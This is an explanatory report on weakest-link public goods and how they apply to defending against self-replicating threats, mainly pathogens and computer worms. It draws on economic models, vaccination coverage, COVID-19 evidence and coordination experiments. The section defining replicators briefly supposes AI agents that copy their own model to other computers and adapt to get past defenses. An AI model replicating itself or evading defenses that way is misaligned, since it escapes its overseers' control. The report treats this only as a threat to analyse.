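# Defense against self-replicating threats as a weakest-link global public good

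## What is a weakest-link public good, and what is a self-replicating threat?

A weakest-link public good is a shared benefit whose level equals the smallest contribution anyone makes to it. Economists have applied the term to convoys, which sail at the speed of the slowest ship, to flood defenses and to the eradication of infectious disease. If it also fits defense against other threats that copy themselves, such as computer worms and AI agents that can replicate, a country with excellent defenses may still be only as safe as the worst-defended country. Its next dollar may then do more good in that country than at home.

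A public good, as Paul Samuelson defined it, is one that each person can use without leaving less for anyone else. *Public Goods and the Theory of Government* reproduces this definition, and most writers add that nobody can easily keep others from enjoying the good. The absence of smallpox is a public good, and a global one because people in every country benefit. A dose of vaccine is not, because only one person can use it. The standard worry about public goods is free riding. Each party can enjoy what the others pay for, so each contributes less, and everyone ends up with less of the good than they would together have been willing to buy.

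### How contributions add up

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the total of what everyone contributes. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed that contributions can combine in other ways, and that how they combine affects how much people will give. He used the term "social composition function" for the rule that turns separate contributions into the amount of the good that everyone gets. A plainer name is "aggregation rule".

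His best-known example is Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each owner builds the stretch of dike along their own shore. The sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest stretch, so that stretch sets the level of protection for everyone, and any height an owner builds above it is wasted.

Missile defense, by contrast, is a best-shot good, whose level equals the largest single contribution. When several batteries guard a city against a single incoming missile, only one has to hit it. On the simplest reading, the city is as safe as its best battery makes it, and adding a worse battery doesn't help. Cuts in greenhouse gases, an example from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, are a summation good. They follow the older rule, under which contributions are added together and each ton counts the same whoever cuts it.

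Suppose three defenders contribute 2, 5 and 8 units. The table shows the level of the good before and after one of them adds a unit.

| Aggregation rule | Level at 2, 5, 8 | Lowest adds one | Middle adds one | Highest adds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best-shot | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Under the weakest-link rule, nine of the fifteen units add nothing to the good. If the highest contributor gives three units to the lowest, each defender provides 5, and the weakest-link good rises from 2 to 5 with no change in total spending. The same transfer would leave a summation good unchanged and cut a best-shot good from 8 to 5. Whether it makes sense to pay for somebody else's defenses therefore depends heavily on the rule.

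Free riding is less tempting when protection depends on the lowest contribution rather than the total. If the islander with the lowest dike lowers it by a foot, everyone on the island, including that islander, loses a foot of protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argued on these grounds that free riding should be mildest for weakest-link goods and worst for best-shot goods, and their laboratory games supported this prediction.

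Dikes can still be low even when free riding is mild. Suppose one of two owners would build to 4 feet if that choice alone set the height for the island, and the other would build to 7. Each will match the other's dike up to their own preferred height, called their stand-alone level, and no further. Any common height from 0 to 4 feet is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither owner would change their height unilaterally. Building higher would add no protection, and building lower would lose protection worth more than the money saved.

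Hirshleifer expected the owners to settle on 4 feet, the top of that range. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985) corrected one of the diagrams behind this argument, replacing its curved lines with straight ones because any height the neighbor adds above one's own dike is worth nothing. The equilibrium argument still holds with this correction. The best height for the two owners together is between 4 and 7 feet, where each extra foot benefits the cautious owner and harms the other. So when the parties want different amounts, even the best voluntary outcome can be too low.

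The island is a less secure example of a weakest-link good than it looks, because the cautious owner can extend the dike across the middle of the island and enclose the whole property, as the economist Michael Brooks pointed out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. If two owners split a square island down the middle, each has a shoreline two sides long, and a complete ring takes three. Once one owner has a ring, the neighbor's low dike no longer matters to that owner. The neighbor is also protected by the inner wall and only needs to dike its own shoreline, so together they build five sides of dike, while a joint dike would take four. Brooks therefore counts the shorter dike as part of what the owners gain by cooperating. In one of his cases, where the neighbor wants very little protection, the pair are better off building separately than sharing a dike.

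This objection also applies to disease, because a country that vaccinates its own people has built something like the inner wall. How much a careless neighbor can hurt it depends on what vaccination costs and how much infection still gets through.

### A formula for the cases in between

Few real goods follow the weakest-link or best-shot rule exactly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, count dike building and the control of computer viruses among the many international goods that follow softened versions of these rules. Small contributions count most toward a weaker-link good and large ones toward a better-shot good, but in both cases the other contributions still help.

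One formula covers the whole range. Write g₁ to gₙ for the contributions of n parties, G for the level of the good, and k for an exponent that sets the rule:

G = [(g₁ᵏ + g₂ᵏ + … + gₙᵏ) / n]^(1/k)

Mathematicians call this the power mean. At k = 1 it is the ordinary average, which is the summation rule divided by the number of parties. G approaches the smallest contribution as k falls toward minus infinity and the largest as k rises toward plus infinity. For contributions of 2, 5 and 8, G is 5 at k = 1, about 3.6 at k = −1, about 2.2 at k = −10 and about 7.2 at k = 10.

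Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyze a slightly more general version in which each party's contribution can have a different weight. Weaker-link goods have k below 1. At k = −1, one more unit from the lowest contributor, who gives 2, raises the good by about 0.92, compared with 0.15 from the middle defender and 0.06 from the highest. The highest contributor's extra unit still helps, but only about a fifteenth as much as the lowest contributor's.

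If one contributor gives nothing, the effect depends on k. When k is zero or below, the level of the good is zero however much the others give. When k is between 0 and 1, the others' contributions still provide some of the good. For example, at k = 0.5, contributions of 0, 5 and 8 yield about 2.8. "Weaker-link" therefore covers both goods that one defaulter can destroy and goods that one defaulter can only damage, so it helps to ask which kind a particular defense is.

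The range of possible outcomes on Anarchia, from 0 to 4 feet, arises only when the good depends on the exact minimum. Cornes and Hartley prove that, under ordinary assumptions about preferences, there is a single equilibrium when k is below 1. There are typically several when k is above 1. They also show that as k approaches minus infinity, and the good approaches a weakest-link one, the single equilibrium does not usually approach the outcome that everyone likes best. Hirshleifer's hopeful guess may therefore be a poor guide even to goods that are very nearly weakest-link.

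The power mean is convenient, but other formulas would also work. Hirshleifer suggested ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a smaller weight than the one before. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 8 give a total of 6.5. Equal weights of 1 give the sum, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the minimum.

### Things that copy themselves

In this report, a replicator is a pathogen, worm or AI agent that makes working copies of itself in new hosts. A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help, usually through a flaw in software that the machines all run. A replicating AI agent would be a program built around a trained model that could copy the model and its supporting software to another computer and run them there. It may need far more powerful computers than a worm does.

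All self-replicating threats go through the same cycle. The replicator reaches a susceptible host and makes copies that reach other hosts, until something removes it, such as a patient recovering or dying, a technician wiping the machine, or a cloud company closing the account. Defenders can break the cycle by protecting hosts in advance or by removing the replicator faster. They can also try to prevent the release, which is the first escape or launch into a population of hosts. Preventing release is a different task from limiting spread because a single lapse anywhere is enough for a release, while spread depends on how many hosts are susceptible afterward.

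Pathogens, worms and AI agents differ in how they change and how their hosts can be protected. Pathogens change by random mutation. Vaccine protection against measles usually lasts for decades, while influenza vaccines need regular revision. A worm mostly stays the same until someone writes a new version. Machines can also be protected much faster than people, because a software company can write one patch to fix the flaw and send it to every affected machine at almost no cost per copy, though many owners never install it. Vaccinators have to find each person. A capable AI agent could adapt to each target, looking for another way in when the first fails. A defense would then protect only against the methods the defender foresaw. The arithmetic of epidemics treats protection as a fixed property of the host, so it suits measles better than it would suit such an agent.

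### Reproduction numbers and critical coverage

That arithmetic starts from the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections or copies that each existing one produces. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. R0 (pronounced "R nought") is the value of R when no host is protected. In *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Scott Barrett puts R0 at about 6 for polio and says it can be more than twice as large for measles. R0 also varies by place. Crowding raises it, which is partly why smallpox was harder to eliminate on the Indian subcontinent than in Africa.

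Now protect a share p of the hosts. If hosts mix evenly, so that each is equally likely to meet any other, a share p of the contacts that would have passed on the infection comes to nothing. What remains is

R = (1 − p)R0

Setting R equal to 1 and solving for p gives the critical coverage, 1 − 1/R0. For polio that is 1 − 1/6, or about 83 percent. Coverage of 80 percent, just below this threshold, leaves R at 1.2, so an outbreak grows by a fifth with every round of infection and is about six times as large after ten rounds. At 90 percent, R is 0.6, and a hundred cases fall to fewer than one after ten rounds. The remaining tenth of the population is safe from the virus without vaccination because too few people can pass it on. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity.

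The calculation assumes a vaccine that always works. If the vaccine protected 80% of recipients, R for polio would be 1.2 even if everyone took it.

In Barrett's definitions, a country has eliminated a disease when its vaccination coverage reaches the critical level, which ends spread there, and the world has eradicated the disease when every country's coverage reaches that level. Eradication therefore requires the lowest national coverage to be at least 1 − 1/R0. This is an all-or-nothing version of the weakest-link rule. Raising the lowest country's coverage from 65 to 75 percent spares many people there from polio but does not achieve eradication, because 75 percent is still below the critical level.

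The minimum matters only because countries are partly separate. Take three of equal size with polio coverage of 95, 95 and 65 percent. The average is 85 percent. If everyone in the three mixed evenly with everyone else, R would be 0.9 and the disease would die out, with the two strong countries making up for the weak one. But people mostly meet others from their own country. With each population keeping largely to itself, R is 0.3 in the strong countries and 2.1 in the weak one, where polio persists and from which it travels. The aggregation rule, in other words, depends on who mixes with whom. (The same thing happens inside a country, where one badly covered district can keep a disease going behind a good national average.)

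An imported case does little harm in the strong countries, where at an R of 0.3 it leads on average to fewer than one further case. But a country that has only eliminated a disease must keep paying for vaccination as long as the disease survives anywhere else. Botswana, for example, had already eliminated smallpox when the disease came back in from South Africa. After eradication, every country can stop vaccinating and save that expense. The last country to act has little reason to take this saving into account, so, as Barrett shows, agreement on the goal will not always be enough to reach it.

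## When does one weak country undo the defenses of the others?

Whether one weak country can undo the others' work depends on which job the defenders are doing. Defense against a self-replicating threat involves four jobs: preventing a release, stopping spread at home, ending spread in every country, and inventing a countermeasure to something new. Each has its own aggregation rule, which is the way national efforts combine into an overall result. The same weak country may therefore ruin one job and only slightly hinder another, a difference missing from the pandemic slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe".

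### Preventing a release

The world gets through a year without a release only if every country does. If accidents in different countries are independent, the world's chance of doing so is the product of the individual countries' chances.

As an illustration, suppose 199 careful countries each have a 0.01 percent chance per year of releasing a self-replicating threat, and one careless country has a 5 percent chance. The chance of a year with no release is 0.9999¹⁹⁹ × 0.95, or 93.1 percent, which leaves a 6.9 percent risk of at least one release. If all 199 careful countries halve their risk, the total falls to 5.9 percent. If only the careless country improves, and matches the others at 0.01 percent, the total falls to 2.0 percent, which is about five times as large a reduction. Over ten years, the chance of at least one release is 51 percent if nothing changes, 46 percent if the 199 halve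 their risk, and 18 percent if the careless country matches them.

Still, a product differs from a strict minimum. If the 199 careful countries halved their risk, they would lower the total risk by a percentage point, whereas under the weakest-link rule they would gain nothing. The careless country dominates only because its 5 percent risk exceeds the others' combined risk of roughly 2 percent. If the careful countries were somewhat less careful, at 0.1 percent each, their combined risk would exceed the careless country's.

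| World's yearly risk of a release | 199 countries at 0.01% | 199 countries at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One country at 5% | 6.9% | 22.2% |
| The 199 halve their risk | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| The one matches the 199 | 2.0% | 18.1% |

In the right-hand column, the many ordinary countries are the bigger problem. Concentrating on the worst country's laboratories therefore makes sense only if the risk is concentrated there. When every country's risk is small, the total is close to the sum of the risks, so cutting any country's risk by a hundredth of a percentage point helps by nearly the same amount. Like stricter rules such as the power mean at k = 0, the product falls to zero when any factor is zero, so a country that is certain to have an accident makes a release certain, however much the others spend.

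Carelessness abroad can also lower the value of a country's own precautions. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, model this with airlines that scan their own passengers' bags but not bags transferred from other carriers. Let p be the chance that a bomb comes through an airline's own check-in desk, L the loss if one goes off, and X the airline's expected loss from transferred bags. If a second bomb would add nothing to the damage, as they assume, scanners are worth p(L − X) to the airline rather than pL. As X approaches L, the scanners become worthless because the airline is likely to suffer the loss anyway.

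The upper limit on X depends on how many victims one failure can reach. A dangerous bag goes onto only one plane, so among a large number of airlines with no scanners, X reaches at most about 63 percent of L, even if carriers pass on every such bag. On a computer network, an intruder who gets into one machine can often attack all the others, so X approaches L as the number of unprotected machines grows. If there are ten parties and each unprotected one has a 20 percent chance of passing on the harm, X is 18 percent of L for the airlines and 87 percent for the network. A released replicator is more like the network intruder, because copying allows one release to reach every country.

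Safe laboratories work like scanners at the check-in desk. They prevent outbreaks that would have started at home but don't protect against a pathogen that escaped somewhere else. Vaccination protects against a pathogen wherever it came from, and Kunreuther and Heal point out that this reverses the incentive. A person has a strong reason to get vaccinated when the people around them are unvaccinated, but little reason when they are vaccinated. A country likewise gains more from this kind of defense when its neighbors are weak.

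### Stopping spread at home

If a disease has an R0 of 6, the critical vaccination coverage is 83 percent. A country that has vaccinated 90 percent of its people has an R of 0.6. An infected traveler who arrives from abroad infects 0.6 people on average, who infect 0.36 more, and so on. The series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … adds up to 1/(1 − 0.6), so each imported case leads to an average of 2.5 cases, counting itself. The country next door has vaccinated only 60 percent of its people, so its R is 2.4, the disease keeps circulating there, and infected travelers keep crossing the border.

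If a hundred infected people cross the border in a year, the better-defended country has 250 cases. It would have none if its neighbor had eliminated the disease. Its vaccination program still protects it, because without one the same hundred arrivals would start an epidemic with an R of 6. Raising coverage to 95 percent would reduce the 250 cases to 143, whereas under a strict minimum, where the weakest country's effort sets everyone's protection, the extra coverage would have no effect.

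The neighbor does prevent the country from stopping vaccination. If coverage slips to 84 percent, R rises to 0.96 and each imported case leads to 25. At 83 percent, R is just above 1 and an outbreak can keep growing. Barrett quotes the public health specialist Alan Hinman on the "extremely high cost of maintaining zero incidence" while vaccination must continue. Hinman concluded that elimination may be a poor investment for a country even where eradication is a good one for the world.

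The country can also try to reduce the number of infected arrivals. *Should international borders re-open?* estimated that Australia's travel bans cut imported COVID-19 cases by about 88 percent between January and June 2020. In the example, a cut of that size would reduce infected arrivals from 100 to 12 and cases from 250 to 30.

Cutting arrivals by 90 percent would do much less for the neighbor. Where R is 2.4, cases multiply tenfold in under three rounds of infection, so the cut delays an epidemic by less than three rounds and does not prevent it. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* modeled the first weeks of COVID-19 and likewise found that cutting traffic by up to 90 percent had only a modest effect unless countries also reduced transmission among their own people.

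Arrivals therefore matter far more to some countries than to others. In *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19* (2020), Russell and colleagues compared the cases expected from travelers with those arising locally. They found that imports would have added little in many countries. The exceptions were countries with few cases and many arrivals, and countries whose epidemics were near the tipping point. *A methodology for estimating SARS-CoV-2 importation risk by air travel into Canada* reviews other modeling work with similar findings, and notes that imports may also matter early in a pandemic and when a new variant appears. A badly defended country thus has the largest effect on countries that have almost eliminated the disease or are barely containing it.

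### Ending spread everywhere

Eradication depends on the country with the lowest vaccination coverage, so a neighbor with 60 percent coverage can block it on its own, even though people in the well-vaccinated country stay as safe as before.

The same rule applied to the measles status of the Americas. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO 2025) announced in November 2025 that the whole region was no longer considered free of endemic measles, because the virus had been circulating in one country, Canada, for at least twelve months. Canada's failure to stop the virus did not by itself make a child in Chile much more likely to catch measles. That risk depends on vaccination in Chile and on how many infected travelers arrive there.

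Even a rich country that has vaccinated against measles for decades, such as Canada, can be a weak link. Canada had confirmed 5,162 cases by late October 2025, according to *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The immunologist Dawn Bowdish told CIDRAP that the country had too few family doctors and had cut back its outreach to religious and rural communities.

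Such a gap can be small. If nine tenths of a country's people have 94 percent coverage against the disease with an R0 of 6, and the remaining tenth, a close-knit community, has 54 percent, the average is 90 percent, which looks safe. But an infected member of the community would cause 2.76 new infections if all their contacts were with other members. Even if most of the members' contacts are with outsiders, the disease can keep spreading inside the community as long as more than about 36 percent are with one another, because 0.36 × 2.76 is roughly 1. Measles has a higher R0 and leaves less room for such gaps, since its critical coverage can be above 91 percent.

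The United States, which had been considered free of endemic measles since 2000, lost that status in November 2026, a year after Canada. States had reported 5,412 cases in under two years (Michaud 2025, *Measles Elimination Status*, later update). The epidemic began in Texas with two imported cases and spread to 45 states, according to CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026). Two imported cases would very probably have died out if protection had been above the critical level throughout the population, but gaps in protection within the United States let the infection spread.

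A country may therefore be the wrong unit for finding the weakest link. In *A polycentric approach for pandemic governance*, Paniagua and Rayamajhee (2021) object to treating a pandemic as a single global problem for national governments to solve. They use the political economist Elinor Ostrom's idea of nested externalities, in which a choice made in one household, school or county creates harms and benefits at several other levels at once. They add that no government can produce distancing, mask wearing or self-isolation on its own, because citizens have to supply much of the effort.

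Weakest-link models usually assume that a government chooses its country's contribution. If Paniagua and Rayamajhee are right, the government only influences it. Eradication would still depend on the lowest contribution, but among many communities rather than among countries, and money sent to the weakest government might never reach the weakest community.

### A threat that existing defenses miss

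So far the vaccine has worked against whatever was spreading. When a wholly new pathogen appears, nobody is immune and no vaccine against it exists, so coverage is zero and R is 6 in both the careful country and its neighbor. The careful country's spending on the old vaccine does not protect it from the new disease. One release anywhere can put every country in this position until somebody invents a countermeasure.

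A new strain of a familiar disease can do much the same damage without escaping the vaccine completely. Suppose the vaccine blocks a share e of the infections that would otherwise occur among vaccinated people. At 90 percent coverage,

R = 6(1 − 0.9e)

In a country with 90 percent coverage, R is 0.6 if the vaccine is perfect. If a new strain gets past the vaccine one time in ten, e falls to 0.9, R rises to 1.14 and outbreaks grow again. The country would lose its herd immunity, though the vaccine may still prevent most severe illness.

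COVID-19 roughly followed this pattern. Sandler's *COVID-19 Activities* (2023) describes how new strains evaded vaccine antibodies and reinfected people who had recovered, which ended hopes of herd immunity for the time being. Sandler argues that high vaccination rates also make new strains less likely to appear. If so, low coverage abroad exposes a well-vaccinated country to a greater risk of new strains. The example's figure of 2.5 cases per traveler leaves out this risk because it applies only while travelers bring the old strain.

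Hospitals, quarantine facilities, contact tracers and laboratories that can identify an unknown virus keep some of their value, however, because they are useful against many diseases, including new ones. Until a vaccine exists, a country that wants R below 1 has to prevent the same 83 percent of transmission by other means, and it has a better chance of doing so with these defenses in place. Discovering the vaccine is a best-shot good, since one success can serve everyone. After that, countries have to vaccinate people, and the lowest coverage matters again.

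### Was COVID-19 control a weakest-link game?

In the first months of the pandemic, Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argued that it was. They extended the weakest-link model from eradication to every measure for containing the virus, including distancing, contact tracing, masks and eventual vaccination. In their model each country i chooses a level of virus control qᵢ and receives

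Πᵢ = Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the cost of its own controls and the benefit Bᵢ depends only on Q, the lowest level that any country chooses. Their reason is that an outbreak anywhere puts all other countries at risk, so that a government which relaxes its controls and lets one start harms everybody. They set the softer weaker-link version aside for simplicity.

Death figures suggest that New Zealand gained from controlling the virus better than the worst-performing country in the world, although the model, taken literally, implies that it gained nothing. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, compares actual deaths with the number that past trends would predict. For 2020 and 2021 together, it estimates 520.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people in Bulgaria, but fewer deaths than expected in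 seven places, including New Zealand, Japan, Taiwan and Mongolia.

Estimates of excess mortality for single countries are uncertain. An earlier paper, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, put Bolivia highest, at 734.9 excess deaths per 100,000. But it also put Iceland, New Zealand and Taiwan below zero, and a gap of several hundred deaths per 100,000 is too large to attribute to the method.

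Unequal access to vaccines does not explain the gap in deaths either, because the gap opened before most people could get vaccinated. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* covers 40 industrialized countries over 52 weeks before mass vaccination. Deaths were 3 to 6 percent below the expected level in Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, and at least 20 percent above it in the United States, Czechia, Slovakia and Poland.

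Several of the most successful places are islands, which can control their borders more easily, but another, Mongolia, lies between China and Russia. The World Happiness Report (2021) adds that East Asian countries did better than the United States and Europe despite their close trade and travel ties to China, where the outbreak began. It attributes their success to border controls and quarantine for arriving passengers, along with masks, distancing and disease surveillance.

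Barrett's own model, which started this line of work, fits this pattern better than the extension does. Only eradication depends on the minimum across countries. While a disease is still circulating, an unvaccinated person's risk depends on a weighted average of infection at home and abroad, with more weight on home when borders are less porous. When other countries vaccinate more, a country's best response is therefore to vaccinate less, since it imports some herd immunity. In a weakest-link game, its best response would be to match the others, up to its stand-alone level.

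Whether one weak country undoes the others' defenses also depends on the activity. *COVID-19 Activities* counts quarantine, immunization and outbreak tracking as weakest-link goods, but treats the benefits of masks and distancing as mainly national. A leaky quarantine for people leaving an infected country does expose every other country, but a quarantine for people arriving, like New Zealand's, mostly protects the country that runs it.

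Caparrós and Finus accepted that shutting other countries out changes the game, but they doubted that any country could keep it up for long in such a connected world. The evidence partly supports them. Twenty countries and territories had negative excess mortality in 2020, but only New Zealand and Barbados did in 2021. Closed borders were also expensive, which death counts don't show. A country that has to close its borders for two years is still harmed by its neighbors' failures, but it may save thousands of lives if vaccines arrive before the virus does.

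The strict weakest-link model therefore describes COVID-19 control as a whole poorly. A weaker-link model that puts a heavy weight on each country's own efforts fits better, though that weight would have to shrink as months passed and borders reopened.

### When "nullify" is the right word

When vaccines already stop a disease, one weak country undoes the others' work only if they were aiming for eradication. The others then lose the savings from never having to vaccinate again. A government that wanted only to protect its own people still gets most of that protection.

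Preventing a release is a weakest-link problem when one country's risk is larger than all the others' combined and one release does about as much harm as several. Both conditions can fail. Two hundred countries with mediocre safety records can together pose more danger than one country with a terrible record, and an escaped pathogen that is already circulating everywhere may do little extra harm.

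The weakest-link model fits best when the pathogen that escapes is new, or has changed enough to get past existing vaccines. Even then, the model applies only to defenses against particular pathogens, and it stops applying in each country when a working countermeasure reaches enough people there.

The ordinary situation, a well-defended country beside a badly defended one, falls between these cases. The neighbor undoes the well-defended country's defenses only if infected travelers arrive faster than that country can find them and its own protection is too thin or patchy to keep R below 1. If either condition fails, the neighbor only adds to the country's expenses, which the country can reduce by spending more at its own border or by helping to pay for vaccination in the neighboring country.

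## Will equal defenders settle on strong protection?

If every country has the same costs and benefits, and the level of protection is the lowest that any of them chooses, they all want the same outcome and in theory should reach it easily. In laboratory experiments, however, large groups of students who play this game for money, without talking to one another, usually end up at or near the weakest protection available.

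### Why everyone matches the lowest

When all defenders are identical, the model that Caparrós and Finus applied to COVID-19 gives each of them

B(min q) − C(q)

For example, suppose the benefit B is 12 times the lowest level of protection that anyone chooses, and the cost C is the square of the defender's own level q. A defender whose choice alone set the outcome would receive a net benefit of 12q − q². This is highest at q = 6, where a small increase in protection adds as much to the cost as to the benefit, so 6 is the stand-alone level.

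Suppose the lowest level among the other defenders is 4. A defender who matches it receives 48 − 16 = 32. Going up to 5 raises the cost but not the benefit, giving 48 − 25 = 23, and going down to 3 gives 36 − 9 = 27. Matching is therefore best, and the same is true at every level up to 6. Above that, a defender does better by staying at 6. If the others are all at 8, for example, matching them gives 96 − 64 = 32, while staying at 6 gives 72 − 36 = 36.

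Any common level from 0 to 6 is therefore an equilibrium. If everyone is at level 2, each defender receives 20 and can't do better by changing level alone, although each would receive 36 if everyone were at level 6.

The best of these equilibria is also the best outcome for the group. At a common level q, n identical defenders together receive n(12q − q²), which is again highest at q = 6. As Caparrós and Finus put it, identical defenders need only coordination: they have to settle on one of several outcomes that each would keep to. When stand-alone levels differ, defenders in this game need cooperation to sustain an outcome that at least one of them would otherwise leave.

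Under the summation rule, even identical defenders need cooperation. Suppose there are two defenders with the same costs as before, and each gets a benefit of 12 times their total provision. Each stops at 6, because it counts only the 12 that another unit brings to itself and ignores the 12 that it brings to the other. They receive 108 each after costs, but would receive 144 each if both provided 12. If they agree on 12 and one provides only 6, that one receives 180, so each gains by breaking the agreement. Under the best-shot rule, once one defender provides 6, the other receives 72 by providing nothing, twice what the provider receives, so each would rather wait for the other to act. Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, a defender who breaks a promise to provide 6 ends up worse off.

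### What players do

Harrison and Hirshleifer compared the three rules under two orders of play. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for every rule. When players made sealed bids at the same time, they got only part of the way to the ideal outcome. This difference makes sense for a weakest-link good. If the first defender visibly provides 6, the second does best to match it, and the first can count on that, whereas with sealed bids each has to guess what the other will provide.

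The guessing gets much harder in a larger group. In the best-known experiment on the subject, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates choose an effort from 1 to 7, again without communicating. Each student earned, in cents,

60 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort)

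The table shows some of the payoffs. Every outcome in which everyone chooses the same number is an equilibrium, and everyone prefers the one at 7.

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 2 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 130 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | – | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | – | – | 80 | 60 |
| 1 | – | – | – | 70 |

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that the students' first-round choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent had dropped to 1. When everyone chose 1, each student earned 70 cents a round, a little over half of what they could have earned.

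Confusion about the rules doesn't explain the result. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 percent of students chose 7 immediately, and 96 percent were choosing it by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought back the cost of effort, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds, even though almost all of them had just been choosing 7.

Pairs did far better, but only if the partners stayed together. With the same partner in every round, 90 percent of students reached 7 within seven rounds. Choices showed no clear trend when partners changed each round. So a small group is not enough by itself, and the players also seem to need a chance to build a record with each other.

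The strictness of the rule may matter as well. When pay depended on the median effort instead of the lowest, groups of nine mostly stayed at their first-round level rather than falling to the bottom. Devetag and Ortmann caution in *When and Why?*, a survey of this research, that the two payoff tables also differed in how heavily they penalized a wrong guess. But they also describe a later experiment that varied the rule and the group size separately, in which first-round choices responded more strongly to the rule than to group size. This is mildly encouraging for weaker-link goods, since most real defenses don't depend on the exact minimum.

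### Why large groups collapse

In Van Huyck's game, a player who raises their effort from 1 to 2 pays 10 cents and gets back 20 cents if all the others choose 2 or more. Raising effort is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above one half.

Suppose each of seven other players independently chooses 2 or more with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them do is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. Choosing 2 then yields an average of 80 × 0.48 + 60 × 0.52 = 69.6, while choosing 1 always yields 70. With only one such player, choosing 2 yields an average of 78.

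| Number of others | Average payoff from 2 if each is 90% reliable | Reliability at which 2 beats 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 50% |
| 7 | 69.6 | 90.6% |
| 15 | 64.1 | 95.5% |
| 194 | 60.0 | 99.6% |

In the last row, which is for a world of 195 countries, even the smallest step above the minimum would make sense for a country only if each of the others were about 99.6 percent reliable. Even if the step returned a hundred times its cost instead of twice, the others would still have to be about 97.7 percent reliable. The calculation assumes that countries fail independently. If they tend to fail together, for example because they all depend on the same vaccine supplier, the chance that all of them succeed is higher than these figures imply.

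Caparrós and Finus use a more general version of this argument called quantal response equilibrium. Players in it make mistakes, cheap ones more often than costly ones, and everyone allows for the mistakes of the others. In the usual form, the probability of choosing level j is

P(j) = e^(λVⱼ) / (e^(λV₁) + … + e^(λV₇))

where Vⱼ is the average payoff from choosing j and λ measures how closely players follow the payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they almost always pick whatever pays best.

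If eight players choose at random, a player who picks 2 has a 34 percent chance that none of the others picks 1, and so earns 66.8 on average, while a player who picks 7 earns only about 19. Players who respond to these differences at all will shift toward low numbers, which reduces the earnings from high numbers further and leads players to choose even lower ones. For large λ nearly everyone chooses 1, so in this game players who follow the payoffs more closely end up worse off.

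Players can also doubt one another because they don't know each other's costs. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) models players who start out identical, then each privately learn their own cost of providing the good. In one case, the benefit from level G is G − G²/2, and half of all players have a cost below 0.25 per unit. A player with a cost of 0.25 has a stand-alone level of 0.75, but provides only 0.5 when paired with one other player of unknown cost, even in the best equilibrium. At that level, providing more would be worth 0.5 per unit if it counted, but it counts only if the other player goes at least as high. That happens half the time, so the expected benefit per unit is 0.25, equal to the cost.

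On average this pair ends up with a third of a unit. If they first told each other their exact costs, they would get half a unit, and Barbieri and Malueg show that both would have reason to be honest. For three players, the formulas give zero without communication, even in the best equilibrium, and an average of 0.4 with it. The example is extreme because it includes a few players whose costs are so high that they want almost none of the good. Vague messages don't solve the problem, because players who can report only whether their costs are likely to be high or low have no equilibrium in which they all tell the truth.

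### What restored high effort

Several remedies that worked in the laboratory reduce how reliable the other players must be for high effort to be worthwhile. Brandts and Cooper raised the payoff for high common effort, as a bonus would, and Goeree and Holt lowered the cost of effort. Devetag and Ortmann report that both changes led more players to choose high effort.

Excluding unreliable players also works. Caparrós and Finus report an experiment by Riedl and colleagues in which players who could exclude others from the group were able to reach the best outcome. Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) tested a harsher rule, which excluded whoever contributed least, and it also made groups substantially more efficient. A country can close its border to a neighbor with poor vaccination coverage, but eradicating a disease still requires ending it in that neighbor. Exclusion from trade or travel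 acts instead as a penalty.

Groups also did better with good advice from people who had played before, especially when all the players knew that everyone had received it. Simply letting players state their intentions may be enough. Blume and Ortmann used van Huyck's payoffs and let each player announce an intended number before choosing. The announcements were not binding, but they helped groups start high and converge quickly on the best equilibrium. Weber started with small groups that had learned to coordinate and added members slowly, showing each newcomer the group's history. Effort could then stay high as the group grew.

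Announcements are believable in van Huyck's game because nobody gains by misleading the others. A player who secretly means to choose 1 will earn 70 whatever the others do. The game theorist Robert Aumann suspected that announcements would be less credible if players could benefit from other people's effort while withholding their own, and one of the experiments in Devetag and Ortmann's survey supports him. While a disease is still circulating, a country does benefit from its neighbors' vaccination even if it doesn't vaccinate, because fewer infected people arrive. A country's promise to vaccinate is therefore weaker evidence of what it will do than a player's announcement in van Huyck's game.

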